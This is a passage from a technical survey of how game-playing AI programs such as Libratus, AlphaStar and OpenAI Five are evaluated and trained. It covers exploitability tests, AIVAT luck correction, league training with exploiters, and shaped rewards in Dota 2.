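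They first checked the method on policies whose exploitability they knew. In Leduc hold'em, it found 86% of the exploitability of a random player and 93% for a policy from a standard learning algorithm. In a larger hold'em game, the trained opponent found 99% of the random player's exploitability and LBR found 65%. Against a player that always calls, LBR found 99% and the trained opponent found 69%. Neither test is always better, so this kind of check is worth doing before relying on either in a new game.

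In the Leduc experiments, a near-equilibrium policy beat the learned policy comfortably but won only about 30% of what a best response would have won. So even a match against a nearly perfect player can understate a program's weaknesses, and is a poor measure of how many mistakes it makes.

Timbers and colleagues then turned to Go and chess, using AlphaZero programs they had trained themselves. In Go, their exploiter learned to exploit the mechanical scoring rule by steering games towards nearly full boards where human players would have given AlphaZero the win. AlphaZero's network rated these positions as certain wins and gave passing such a low probability that the search hardly examined it until the end. In one game, further search cut the estimated value of passing from 1.0 to 0.23, but AlphaZero passed anyway because its search had already visited that move so often. Giving AlphaZero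 more search made the exploit slower to find but did not prevent it. Other researchers have trained programs that regularly beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by leading it into positions it misjudges.

In chess, the exploiter beat a version of AlphaZero from early in training but failed against later ones. Timbers and colleagues suspect that it never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. They rated the fully trained chess program as fairly weak, so the failure probably reflects the limits of the test more than the strength of the program.

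### Separating skill from luck

Even when win rate is the right measure, luck makes it hard to estimate. Libratus beat Dong Kim by 29 mbb per hand over about 30,000 hands, with a published uncertainty of 78. Like ReBeL's 69, this must be the standard error of the average, so the 95% interval for the true margin runs from about −124 to +182. Professionals consider 50 a sizable margin, so either Libratus or Kim could have been much the better player.

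The standard deviation of a single hand works out at 78 × √30,000, or about 13,500 mbb. To distinguish a true advantage of 29 from zero, the two would have to play about

(1.96 × 13,500 / 29)² ≈ 830,000 hands

At the pace of the original 20-day match, this would take a year and a half. In 2015 another program, Claudico, lost to four professionals by over 90 mbb per hand across 80,000 hands, and even that result was only borderline statistically significant.

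*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to remove much of this luck. Suppose one card in four would make the program's position worth +8, and any other card would make it worth −2. The average is 0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 2 = 0.5. If the good card comes, AIVAT subtracts the 7.5 points of good luck from the final result, and if another card comes, it adds 2.5. These corrections average 0.25 × (−7.5) + 0.75 × 2.5 = 0. They would average zero even if the estimates of +8 and −2 were wrong, so bad estimates remove less luck but don't bias the result.

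AIVAT applies the same correction to the program's own random choices, such as whether to bluff, because the program's probabilities are known. It also replaces the program's actual hand with an average over all the hands it could have held, weighted by how likely the program was to play each of them that way. This is valid because the opponent could not see the cards and would have acted the same. In no-limit hold'em, the full method cut the standard deviation by 68%, so about a tenth as many hands give the same precision. Correcting only for the cards cut the standard deviation by 18%.

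With better estimates from DeepStack's own value network, the reduction was 85%. The correction could reverse a player's apparent result. Martin Sturc won 515 mbb per hand in actual chips, but his corrected result was a small loss. The margin of error on the uncorrected result was almost five times as wide as on the corrected one. Similarly, ReBeL's 7,500 hands against Dong Kim gave a smaller standard error than Libratus's 30,000.

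AIVAT can be abused by choosing its value estimates after seeing the results. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation in the AIVAT Family of Techniques* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) demonstrates this on the 10,000 hands that Pluribus played against five professionals at a time. One set of estimates made every player at the table appear to win over 2,000 mbb per hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. Other sets could make any given player appear to have won or lost, with overwhelming statistical significance. The proof that AIVAT is unbiased assumes that the estimates don't depend on the data, so researchers have to fix them before the match.

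Juho Kim and Sandholm stress that the published Pluribus result was correct, but it depends on the AIVAT correction because Pluribus finished those 10,000 hands with fewer chips than it started with. They also propose giving less weight to hands with uncertain value estimates, which reduced the number of hands needed by up to 43% but can introduce some bias. AIVAT and its refinements make win rates more precise, but they cannot reveal a weakness that no opponent tried to exploit.

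### Public challenges and ladders

Nobody can compute an exact best response in Dota 2 or StarCraft II, and neither game has an equivalent of LBR. Berner and colleagues instead invited the public to look for weaknesses in their Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five. Over four days in April 2019, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against it in an event called the Arena. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of the games, losing 42 to 29 teams.

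That percentage includes 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, some before play had properly begun. Berner and colleagues counted these as wins, though they note that a few teams probably left for technical or personal reasons. Without the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%, so counting them makes little difference to the win rate.

The Arena's stated purpose was to test whether anyone could beat the program consistently, but it was a weaker test of that. Teams played only 2.3 games each on average, so most had little time to find a weakness and use it again. The totals also don't show how the losses were distributed. Of the 29 winning teams, one might have won 14 games and the rest one each, or 13 might have won two each and the rest one. The first pattern would suggest a repeatable exploit, while the second could be luck. A similar challenge would be more informative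 if it reported results by team and let the winners keep playing.

A ladder rating is even less informative, because it averages results over whichever players are on the ladder. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that AlphaStar's ladder games did not measure how well opponents could exploit it through repeated play. A player who meets a program only once is unlikely to discover a weakness and has no later game in which to exploit it.

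## StarCraft: choosing opponents and adding human games

A StarCraft II player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. Each player uses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and call for different strategies. DeepMind and the game's publisher, Blizzard, opened the game to researchers in 2017. *StarCraft II* (2017) reports that programs that learned from scratch could not yet beat even the easiest built-in opponent.

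Two years later, DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the top league of human players. Like AlphaZero, AlphaStar used self-play and a learned value function, but it did not search. It also needed a managed population of opponents and a large collection of human games, neither of which AlphaZero used.

### Cycles and undiscovered strategies

According to Vinyals and colleagues, plain self-play is not enough in StarCraft partly because strategies beat each other in cycles. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) traces this to forgetting, since a program that trains only against its latest version may lose the ability to beat older ones.

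The other reason is that some good strategies are too long to discover by chance. Suppose a program has learned to build ground units and control them well. To find out whether air units would be better, it has to construct the right buildings, produce the units and fight well with them, over thousands of steps. Even if this took only 20 specific decisions and the program made each one 10% of the time, it would make all 20 only once in 10^20 attempts. A clumsy attempt with air units loses to competent play with ground units, so training makes the program even less likely to try air units again.

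League training, which means training against a changing population of agents, deals with the cycles. The human games deal mainly with discovery.

### Choosing opponents

In fictitious self-play, an agent plays against all earlier versions of itself equally often, not just the current one. If the agent learns a best response to that mixture each time, the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. But the agent wastes many games on old versions it nearly always beats.

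Prioritized fictitious self-play chooses opponents according to how often the agent beats them. The probability that agent A plays opponent B is

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C])

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents C. The default weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours the hardest opponents. A larger p favours them more strongly, and an opponent that A always beats gets no games at all.

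Suppose A beats three opponents with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. With p = 2, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, which add up to 1.07. The table shows the share of games each opponent gets under different rules.

| A's chance of winning | Equal shares | Hard weighting, p = 1 | Hard weighting, p = 2 | x(1 − x) weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 7% | 1% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
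| 0.1 | 33% | 60% | 76% | 21% |

Vinyals and colleagues do not give a value for the exponent p in their formula. DI-engine, an open-source library with an AlphaStar-style league, squares the weights when a main agent practises against strong past exploiters.

The difference matters most when a single opponent has found a weakness. Suppose A wins 95% of its games against 99 opponents but only 10% against the hundredth. With equal shares, A still wins 94% of its games overall and meets the hundredth opponent in only 1% of them, so the weakness has little effect on training. With squared hard weighting, that opponent gets about 77% of the games. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as moving from optimising the average result towards optimising the worst case, which is close to what low exploitability requires.

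Under hard weighting, a struggling agent may lose almost every game and learn little from the losses. For such agents, AlphaStar's developers used the weighting x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about equal strength.

### The league

AlphaStar's league had twelve agents in training, four for each race. From time to time, each agent added a frozen copy of itself to the pool of opponents, which had grown to almost 900 players by the end of training.

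| Agent | Number | Opponents | Adds a frozen copy | Returns to the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% self-play; 50% prioritized play against all past players; 15% against past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents; when it wins under 20% of the time, half its games are against earlier ones | After beating all three main agents more than 70% of the time, or after 4 billion steps | Every time it adds a copy |
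| League exploiter | 6 | Prioritized play against all past players | After beating every past player more than 70% of the time, or after 2 billion steps | With 25% probability when it adds a copy |

Only the main agents have to play well against everyone. A main exploiter succeeds if it finds one trick that beats the current main agents, even if any other opponent could easily stop it. Its frozen copy then stays in the pool, so the main agents keep practising against the trick. League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the pool can beat. Resetting the exploiters returns them to human-like play, so they are more likely to find a different weakness next time.

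Vinyals and colleagues counted trios of players in the final pool in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors. They found around 3,000,000 such cycles involving at least one exploiter, or about one in forty of all possible trios, but only around 200 among the main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, as expected if training was making progress instead of cycling.

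### What the human games supply

The human games came from 971,000 replays by players in the top 22% of Blizzard's rankings. For each race, Vinyals and colleagues trained a network to predict what the player would do next. They trained it further on 16,000 games won by very strong players, which raised its win rate against the built-in Elite opponent from 87% to 96% in Protoss mirror matches.

StarCraft has about 10^26 possible actions at each step, too many for the network to give each one a probability, as AlphaZero's does. Instead, the network chooses the parts of an action in sequence: what to do, when to act next, which units should act, and where. Each choice depends on the earlier ones.

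AlphaStar uses the human games in three ways during reinforcement learning:

- Every agent starts from the imitation policy.
- Every agent pays a penalty when its action probabilities differ from those of the imitation policy. This is like the pull towards a reference policy in magnetic mirror descent, except that the reference is human play.
- In some games, a main agent gets an extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game.

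A statistic called z describes that strategy. It lists the first 20 units and buildings the human made, known as the build order, and records which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. The reward for the build order depends on the edit distance between AlphaStar's list and the human's, which is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. If the human built a pylon, a gateway, an assimilator and a second gateway, and AlphaStar built the same things but left out the assimilator, the distance would be 1. The reward for the record of units, buildings and upgrades depends on how many entries differ from the human's.

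Each type of extra reward is active with a probability of 25%. In other games, the agent gets no z and can choose its own strategy, as it did in its ranked games against people. To use z in a game other than StarCraft, someone would have to know that game well enough to decide which statistics describe a strategy.

The imitation stage may not need nearly a million games. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained imitation agents on a larger collection of about 1.4 million games. Using a tenth of the data gave nearly the same win rate against a built-in opponent, but using even less lowered it. Choosing only strong players' games didn't make up for having fewer of them. Agents trained on the full collection had a win rate of 84%, compared with 65% for those trained only on games by players rated above 6,000, about 2% of the collection. Training on everything and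 then fine-tuning on wins by the best players gave 89%. These figures measure imitation alone, so they don't show how much data the league needs.

### A value function without search

AlphaStar uses its value function only in training, to judge whether a game went better or worse than expected after each action. When it plays, the policy network chooses actions directly, whereas AlphaZero uses its value function to compare possible moves. Vinyals and colleagues say that AlphaStar's approach avoids the difficulties that imperfect models cause for search.

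This also lets the value function use both players' observations during training, while the policy must use only the agent's own. Suppose the opponent has secretly built an army that will almost certainly win. The expected result might be 0 based on the agent's observations alone, but −0.8 based on both players' observations. If the agent then loses, the first estimate attributes a drop of 1 point to its recent actions. With the second estimate, the drop is only 0.2, because the game was already nearly lost. Bad luck therefore has less effect on what the agent learns about its own decisions.

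Vinyals and colleagues trained agents against a fixed group of opponents, with and without giving the value function the opponent's observations. The average win rate was 82% with those observations and 22% without them.

They ran the same test on other parts of the learning method. An agent learns from games played by slightly older versions of its policy, so the basic method, V-trace, limits the influence of actions that the current policy would rarely choose. V-trace alone gave a win rate of 49%. Adding TD(λ), which trains the value function partly on its own later predictions, raised this to 73%.

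The last step, from 73% to 82%, came from the upgoing policy update. This update follows the actual course of a game for as long as the agent's actions are at least as good as expected, then switches to the value estimate at the point where the agent makes a poor choice. Suppose a good attack raises the expected result from 0.1 to 0.6, but the agent then blunders and loses. An update based on the final result of −1 would count against the attack. The upgoing update uses the estimate of 0.6 instead, so the attack counts as a gain of 0.5.

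### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues measured the contribution of each part in a simplified setting, with Protoss playing Protoss on one map for 10 billion training steps. That is about a twentieth of what each agent processed in the full run, based on the rate they give for it. They gave each version an Elo score based on 11,000 games. On this scale, a program that does nothing scores 0, the built-in Very Easy opponent 418 and the built-in Elite opponent 603.

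| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| With the penalty for leaving the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| With the strategy statistic z as well | 1,540 |

Without human games, the agent was weaker than the Very Easy opponent. But starting from human play did not help much by itself. Reinforcement learning added 464 points to imitation when a penalty kept the agent close to the imitation policy, but only 84 without the penalty. A project that uses human examples only as a starting point may therefore lose most of their benefit.

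The choice of opponents had a different effect. The second column of the next table shows an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| Prioritized fictitious self-play | 1,273 | 70% |
| Plain self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritized | 1,540 | 71% |

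Plain self-play reached almost as high an Elo rating as the mixture. Only the second column shows that the agent tended to lose to at least one old version of itself that it should have surpassed. Training against old versions prevented this, but training only against them slowed learning considerably. Because a rising average rating can hide forgetting, anyone training by self-play should keep old versions and test against all of them.

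These experiments used main agents only. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The whole population's score when it can choose its best mix of players rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. The larger leagues also had more agents to train, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

### Results against people

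AlphaStar played on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, under anonymous accounts. The imitation agents had an average rating of 3,699, higher than 84% of ranked players, and the final agents were rated higher than 99.8%.

| Final agent | Rating | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 |

AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. It won 61 of 90 games (68%) against human opponents chosen to be close to its own level. *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) incorrectly gives 99.8% as its win rate against humans.

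Thirty games give only a rough estimate of a rating. With 18 wins, the standard error of the win rate is about 9 percentage points, or about 130 rating points under the formula that Vinyals and colleagues used. Even if its rating were two standard errors (260 points) lower, the Zerg agent would still rank above about 99.5% of players. The evidence that AlphaStar was very strong is therefore solid, but the ranking of its three agents is less certain. The ladder games also did not test what opponents could do after studying AlphaStar.

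The published replays show some signs of weakness. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with unusual strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with cannons built near the opponent's base. They attribute these losses to AlphaStar's failure to scout, or send units to see what the opponent is doing.

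Vinyals and colleagues had included a cannon rush among the 17 strategies they used to check AlphaStar's robustness, and AlphaStar's results against those strategies improved during training. But programs played those strategies, and doing well against a program's version of an attack evidently did not guarantee doing well against a skilled human's.

### Speed and camera

A computer can act faster and more precisely than a person, so AlphaStar could win through dexterity instead of strategy. This was a particular concern with the version that won all ten games against the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz in December 2018. That version could see everything its units saw without having to move a camera, and it had looser limits on its speed. TLO was also not playing his usual race. A prototype that used a camera later lost a game to MaNa.

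For the Battle.net games, DeepMind made AlphaStar use a camera view and limited it to 22 actions every five seconds, or 264 a minute. One of these actions can combine selecting units, giving an order and choosing a target, so the game's own counter may count it as three. AlphaStar looked at the game every 370 milliseconds on average and reacted with a further delay of about 110 milliseconds. The figures below show effective actions per minute, as counted by the game. The peak is the rate exceeded only 0.1% of the time.

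| Race | AlphaStar, average | Humans, average | AlphaStar, peak | Humans, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 487 | 671 |
| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 503 | 739 |
| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 |

AlphaStar's average action rate was slightly higher than the human average, but its peaks were much lower. These rates alone can't show whether it had an unfair advantage, because a program can make every action different and accurate. AlphaStar could also select units anywhere on the map and aim outside its camera view more accurately than people can.

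In the simplified tests, AlphaStar did best with the action-rate limit its developers had chosen. Halving the limit barely changed its Elo, from 1,540 to 1,536, but cutting it to a tenth reduced the score to 1,145, and removing it reduced the score to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that faster agents spend their training on detailed unit control instead of learning varied strategies. In the camera test, the imitation agent beat the Elite opponent 87% of the time with the camera and 96% without it. Both tests were against programs, so they don't measure how much AlphaStar's precision helped against people.

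TLO found the final conditions very fair, though he was a member of the AlphaStar team. A commenter on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* argues that people can physically click fast enough but cannot work out what to do fast enough, so clicking speed was never the real difference. If that is right, limiting AlphaStar's actions would not remove its main advantage, and whether that advantage is unfair depends on whether quick calculation is part of the skill being tested.

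### Later leagues

Other groups rebuilt the method on a smaller scale. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a league of one main agent and four exploiters that generated training games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. According to *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021), the two AlphaStar-style systems published by then handled only games between players of the same race. One successor, StarCraft Commander, played about as well as professionals, but Huang and colleagues note that it acted much faster than people because it had no action limit.

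Huang and colleagues at Tencent also rebuilt AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters gradually stopped beating the main agent. Vinyals and colleagues had seen their main exploiters weaken too, and took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. Huang and colleagues suggest instead that the exploiters were failing to find weaknesses that still existed. Either explanation would account for the falling win rate, but the losses to the cannon rush fit Huang and colleagues' explanation better. A league whose exploiters stop winning therefore still needs an independent test for remaining weaknesses.

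ROA-Star gives its exploiters more specific tasks. Some start from the main agent's current policy and perfect one of its most successful strategies. Others start from the imitation policy and practise a strategy that the main agent carries out badly. ROA-Star also learns to predict the opponent's hidden units and buildings, and gets an extra reward when scouting improves the prediction.

After ten days of training with equal resources, ROA-Star's worst win rate against any player from either league was 44%, while the rebuilt AlphaStar's was 1%. The rebuilt AlphaStar's training run was smaller and shorter than DeepMind's, so the original may have been less fragile.

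Huang and colleagues then gave three professionals 20 games each to look for weaknesses, all on one map with both sides playing Protoss. ROA-Star won 32 games and lost 28. It did well at first, but its win rate fell as the professionals became familiar with its play. This is a much better test of exploitability than a ladder, and none of the three found a way to win consistently. The result does not support the paper's description of ROA-Star as superhuman, because the 95% interval for its win rate runs from about 41% to 66%. Twenty games per professional are also too few to show whether the win rate would have kept falling.

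### Has anyone removed the human data?

ROA-Star needed fewer human games than AlphaStar, but it still started from 120,938 replays. Two surveys, *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) and Plaat's 2026 book, still describe StarCraft II play in terms of AlphaStar's combination of human games and a population of opponents.

Mathieu and colleagues removed self-play and trained agents only on recorded human games. Their best agent used a version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches with a learned model of the game instead of the actual rules. To keep the search manageable, it considered only a sample of actions from the imitation policy. Searching during play raised its Elo from 1,425 to 1,578. On the same scale, AlphaStar's best imitation agents score 1,545 and its final agents 2,968. Those final agents had far more computing and a separate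 network for each race, but their lead of almost 1,400 points over Mathieu's best agent suggests how much the league added to what agents can learn from human games.

In the same experiments, search failed when Mathieu and colleagues trained the policy to copy it, as AlphaZero does. The policy soon collapsed to a few actions with inflated value estimates. They think the search was choosing actions that the human games did not cover, where the value function was wrong. AlphaZero would play such a move, lose, and correct the estimate, but an agent that learns only from old recordings plays no new games from which to correct it.

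Newer language-model agents mostly play an easier version of the game. In *DSGBench* (2025), the model chooses from five types of high-level action, such as training units or constructing buildings, and does not control individual units. In *Orak* (2025), the game pauses while the model thinks. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) notes that no existing agent that plays at this high level learns from its own games in a structured way. None of these papers shows how to replace AlphaStar's human data in the full game.

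The most serious challenge comes from programs written by language models. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents a description of StarCraft II, a basic interface and an empty file. The agents wrote programs and improved them by running test games, without replays or a league. Each finished program then played 16 unseen scenarios without help from the language model. At the Elite level, the three programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 12, 16 and 16 games. At the highest level, where the built-in opponent cheats, its three programs won 16, 5 and 12.

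These results show that a strong StarCraft II program doesn't have to begin by imitating replays. Human knowledge may still be necessary, since the language models learned from human writing, which probably includes a good deal about StarCraft. Huang and Xiao also tested the programs only against built-in opponents. AlphaStar's imitation agents beat the Elite opponent in most games but ranked well below Grandmaster level. Programs written to beat the Elite level won at most one game in six against a stronger built-in opponent, so they may have learned to beat a particular opponent more than to play well in general.

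No published agent has so far reached professional level in the full game of StarCraft without using human games. AlphaStar's score of 149 without them comes from a short run, and Vinyals and colleagues did not report what a full-length run would have achieved or whether hand-designed rewards could have replaced human games. The Generals.io program learned a simpler war game with hidden information entirely from self-play, which suggests that hidden information alone does not make human games necessary. In StarCraft, the greater obstacle seems to be the length and precision of the strategies an agent would have to discover.

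## Dota 2: shaped rewards and long time horizons

AlphaStar's developers used human games to teach it strategies that are too long to discover by chance. Dota 2 games are longer still, but OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, started from random play and didn't imitate anyone. In addition to the reward for winning, its developers gave it small rewards, called shaped rewards, for things that good players try to achieve, such as collecting gold and destroying towers.

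A game lasts about 45 minutes and ends when one team destroys the other's main building, the Ancient. OpenAI Five chose an action for each hero every 0.133 seconds, so each hero made about 20,000 decisions per game. If the program learned only from the final result, a win would make all 20,000 decisions look slightly better, including the bad ones. AlphaZero's search eased this problem by supplying a training target for every move, but OpenAI Five did not use search.

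### Learning from 34 seconds at a time

Berner and colleagues trained OpenAI Five with PPO, the policy-gradient method that Rudolph and colleagues later tested on smaller games. The network has about 159 million parameters and takes in about 16,000 numbers describing what the team can see. Its memory carries information from each step to the next, and it outputs a policy and a value. A separate copy of the network controls each of the five heroes.

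PPO compares the result of each action with the value output's prediction, and it limits how much the policy changes at a time. Once an action's probability has changed by 20% from what it was when the game data arrived, further change in the same direction no longer counts as an improvement.

A training game could last up to two hours. At first, the machines playing the games sent their data only after a whole game, by which time the policy had changed thousands of times. Updates from such old data were "often useless or destructive". In the final system, the machines sent 256 decisions at a time, or about 34 seconds of play. Few of these fragments include the end of a game, so training uses the value estimate at the end of each fragment in place of the rewards that come later. The network therefore first learns which situations come shortly before a win, then which situations lead to those,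 and so on back towards the opening.

The training data had to be fresh. In small tests early in training, learning slowed significantly when the data came from a model about eight versions old, a delay of only a few minutes in a run that lasted months. Using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning.

The current agent played 80% of its games against itself and 20% against past versions. Each past version i had a score qᵢ, and the program picked it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^qᵢ. Whenever the current agent beat that version, the program lowered qᵢ by

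0.01 / (N × pᵢ)

where N is the number of past versions. A loss left the score unchanged, so versions that could still win kept coming back as opponents. Dividing by pᵢ keeps a version's score from falling faster just because it plays more often. This resembles AlphaStar's prioritized fictitious self-play, but OpenAI Five had no exploiters.

### The rewards

The developers chose the rewards at the start of the project, based on their knowledge of the game, and changed them little afterwards. These are the main rewards.

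| Event | Reward | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per unit | The hero |
| Gaining or losing health | Up to 2 either way | The hero |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |

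A kill brings a lot of gold and experience, which are also rewarded. The −0.6 penalty for a kill offsets part of that reward, because the total would otherwise be too high.

With these rewards alone, both teams could do well by collecting gold without fighting. The program therefore subtracts the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. If a hero gains 500 gold, worth 3 points, each of the five enemies loses 0.6, so the total is zero. This restores the two-player zero-sum structure that makes self-play safe. However, the agents are learning a game that is not quite Dota 2, because a team can earn more points and still lose, so an equilibrium in one game need not be an equilibrium in the other.

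The second adjustment corrects for time. Heroes become much more powerful as the game goes on, so the late game produces more rewards of every kind. To keep the early game from counting too little, the program multiplies every reward except the one for winning or losing by

0.6^(t/10)

where t is the game time in minutes. After 40 minutes this factor is 0.13, so a barracks is worth 0.78 points and a win is still worth 5.

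The third adjustment divides rewards among teammates. If hero i earns ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where Berner and colleagues call τ "team spirit". Suppose one hero earns 3 points and the others nothing, so the average is 0.6. With τ = 0.3, the hero who earned the points receives 2.28 and each teammate 0.18. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.6.

Sharing all rewards matches the real goal, since the team wins or loses together, but it makes it harder for each hero to learn which of its own actions helped. OpenAI Five's team spirit, the fraction of reward that heroes share, therefore rose from 0.3 to 1 during training. In a small test, a team spirit of 0 gave the fastest progress at the start, but 0.5 soon overtook it.

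In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way to add rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each situation s a score Φ(s), which is zero at the end of the game, and adds a reward of γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) at each step, where γ is the discount factor for one step. Over a whole game, the discounted added rewards cancel except for −Φ(first situation), which no decision can change. OpenAI Five's rewards loosely follow this pattern, but the guarantee does not apply to them because they do not cancel in this way. For example, a hero who loses gold keeps the reward for having gained it.

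### How far ahead the rewards reach

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and a reward n steps away counts for γⁿ of its full value. Berner and colleagues convert this into a horizon in seconds,

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T = 0.133 seconds is the time between decisions. With γ = 0.99926, the horizon is 180 seconds. A reward s seconds away keeps a share of about e^(−s/H), so 20 minutes before a win the reward of 5 has the following value.

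| Horizon | Share that remains | Value of the win |
|---|---|---|
| 180 seconds | 0.13% | 0.006 |
| 360 seconds | 3.6% | 0.18 |
| 840 seconds | 24% | 1.2 |
| 1 hour | 72% | 3.6 |

With a time horizon of 180 seconds, a win is worth about as much at the start of the game as one unit of gold. The reward for winning therefore has almost no direct effect on what the agent learns during most of the game, and the agent has to rely on shaped rewards to learn how to win. With a horizon of 840 seconds, a win at the end outweighs the penalty for one death at the start.

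OpenAI Five's horizon rose from 60 to 840 seconds over the project. When its developers introduced the program in June 2018, they wrote that they had expected such long horizons to require new methods, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one policy sets goals for another (OpenAI, 2018). The program's rewards already had a half-life of five minutes, meaning that a reward five minutes away counted half as much as an immediate one. The longest half-life in the paper that introduced PPO was 0.5 seconds.

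Berner and colleagues continued training a skilled agent, first trained with a 3-minute horizon, at several different horizons. Longer horizons gave higher win rates against the original agent, up to the longest they tried, which was between 6 and 12 minutes, although the gains became smaller. PPO could therefore learn from rewards thousands of steps away. The test does not show that longer horizons would help an untrained agent, and even 12 minutes is about a quarter of a game. A later agent, Rerun, surpassed OpenAI Five with a horizon of no more than 6 minutes, so the longest horizons were not essential.

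### Was shaping necessary?

Berner and colleagues also trained an agent on wins and losses alone, with a horizon of one hour. They measured its skill in TrueSkill, a rating on which random play scores 0 and a player who leads by 8.3 points wins about 80% of games. The agent reached 155. A hand-scripted program that can beat beginners but not amateurs scores about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions scores 254.

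The agent learned much more slowly than with shaped rewards. From watching its games, Berner and colleagues judged that it played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights late in the game. This fits the way value estimates spread backwards from the result.

OpenAI had found something similar in one-against-one Dota 2. An agent that learned only from wins and losses trained about ten times more slowly than one with shaped rewards, and levelled off for a while. It reached 70 TrueSkill, roughly semi-professional level, compared with 90 for the best agent with shaped rewards.

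An agent can therefore learn to play Dota 2 competently without shaped rewards. Neither experiment shows whether it could reach professional level this way. If full training were also ten times slower, a ten-month run would take about eight years. The Generals.io program reached the top of its leaderboard without shaped rewards, but Generals.io is a much simpler game.

### Side effects of the rewards

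Berner and colleagues think the shaped rewards probably influenced OpenAI Five's style. Early versions tended to fight in large groups rather than build up resources. They either won in under 20 minutes or fell behind and lost slowly. At one stage, all five heroes stayed together in one of the three lanes, the paths between the two bases. This earned more in the short term but gave up the resources in the other two lanes. The developers responded by assigning heroes to lanes at random and penalizing them for leaving, though a later test showed that this had made little difference.

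In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost to professionals at The International, the annual Dota 2 championship. Filip Wolski of OpenAI told The Register that the developers reduced the intermediate rewards after the first defeat, in the hope that the program would focus more on winning (*Game over, machines*, 2018). It lost again the next day. It led 9–4 in kills early on but later fell far behind in gold. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* explains that killing weak supporting heroes matters less than killing important ones, who are worth more gold.

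The match rules, as well as the rewards, may have contributed to the program's aggressive style. Until shortly before the championship, they gave each hero an invulnerable courier, instead of one vulnerable courier per team. The couriers kept bringing healing items, so the heroes could attack without going home to recover. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributes the program's high-pressure style to this rule.

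An accidental discovery gave clearer evidence that the shaped rewards could diverge from the real goal of winning. While investigating a fault, a member of the team set 128 of the network's parameters to zero, and the changed agent won about 55% of its games against the unchanged one. Its shaped reward stayed about the same, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had not produced this improvement. Researchers who use shaped rewards should therefore also track win rate against fixed opponents.

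Errors in the rewards can also go unnoticed when an agent plays well. The June 2018 version beat amateur teams even though a bug gave it a large penalty for reaching level 25.

### What the program did not learn

Several parts of the game never came under the network's control:

- OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.
- Its matches excluded items that let a player control several units at once.
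- Fixed rules chose the order in which heroes bought items and improved their abilities.
- Other rules controlled the courier and decided which items each hero kept ready for use.

During training, the program randomly varied which items each hero bought, partly based on what people usually buy for that hero. According to Berner and colleagues, it used no other data from human games.

Adding heroes was harder than early tests suggested. In a small experiment from scratch, early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. But when the team expanded the main agent's pool to as many as 25, its play with the new heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of human players after several weeks (OpenAI, 2019). It was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match against the world champions.

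The program picked its heroes using an extra output that predicted the probability of winning. The developers recorded this prediction over the first moments of a game for each of the 4.9 million possible pairs of teams. A search then chose the hero that left the opponent with the worst options. The choice of heroes could decide a match. At an exhibition in August 2018, the audience chose a deliberately bad team for the program, which predicted a 2.9% chance of winning and lost (OpenAI, 2018).

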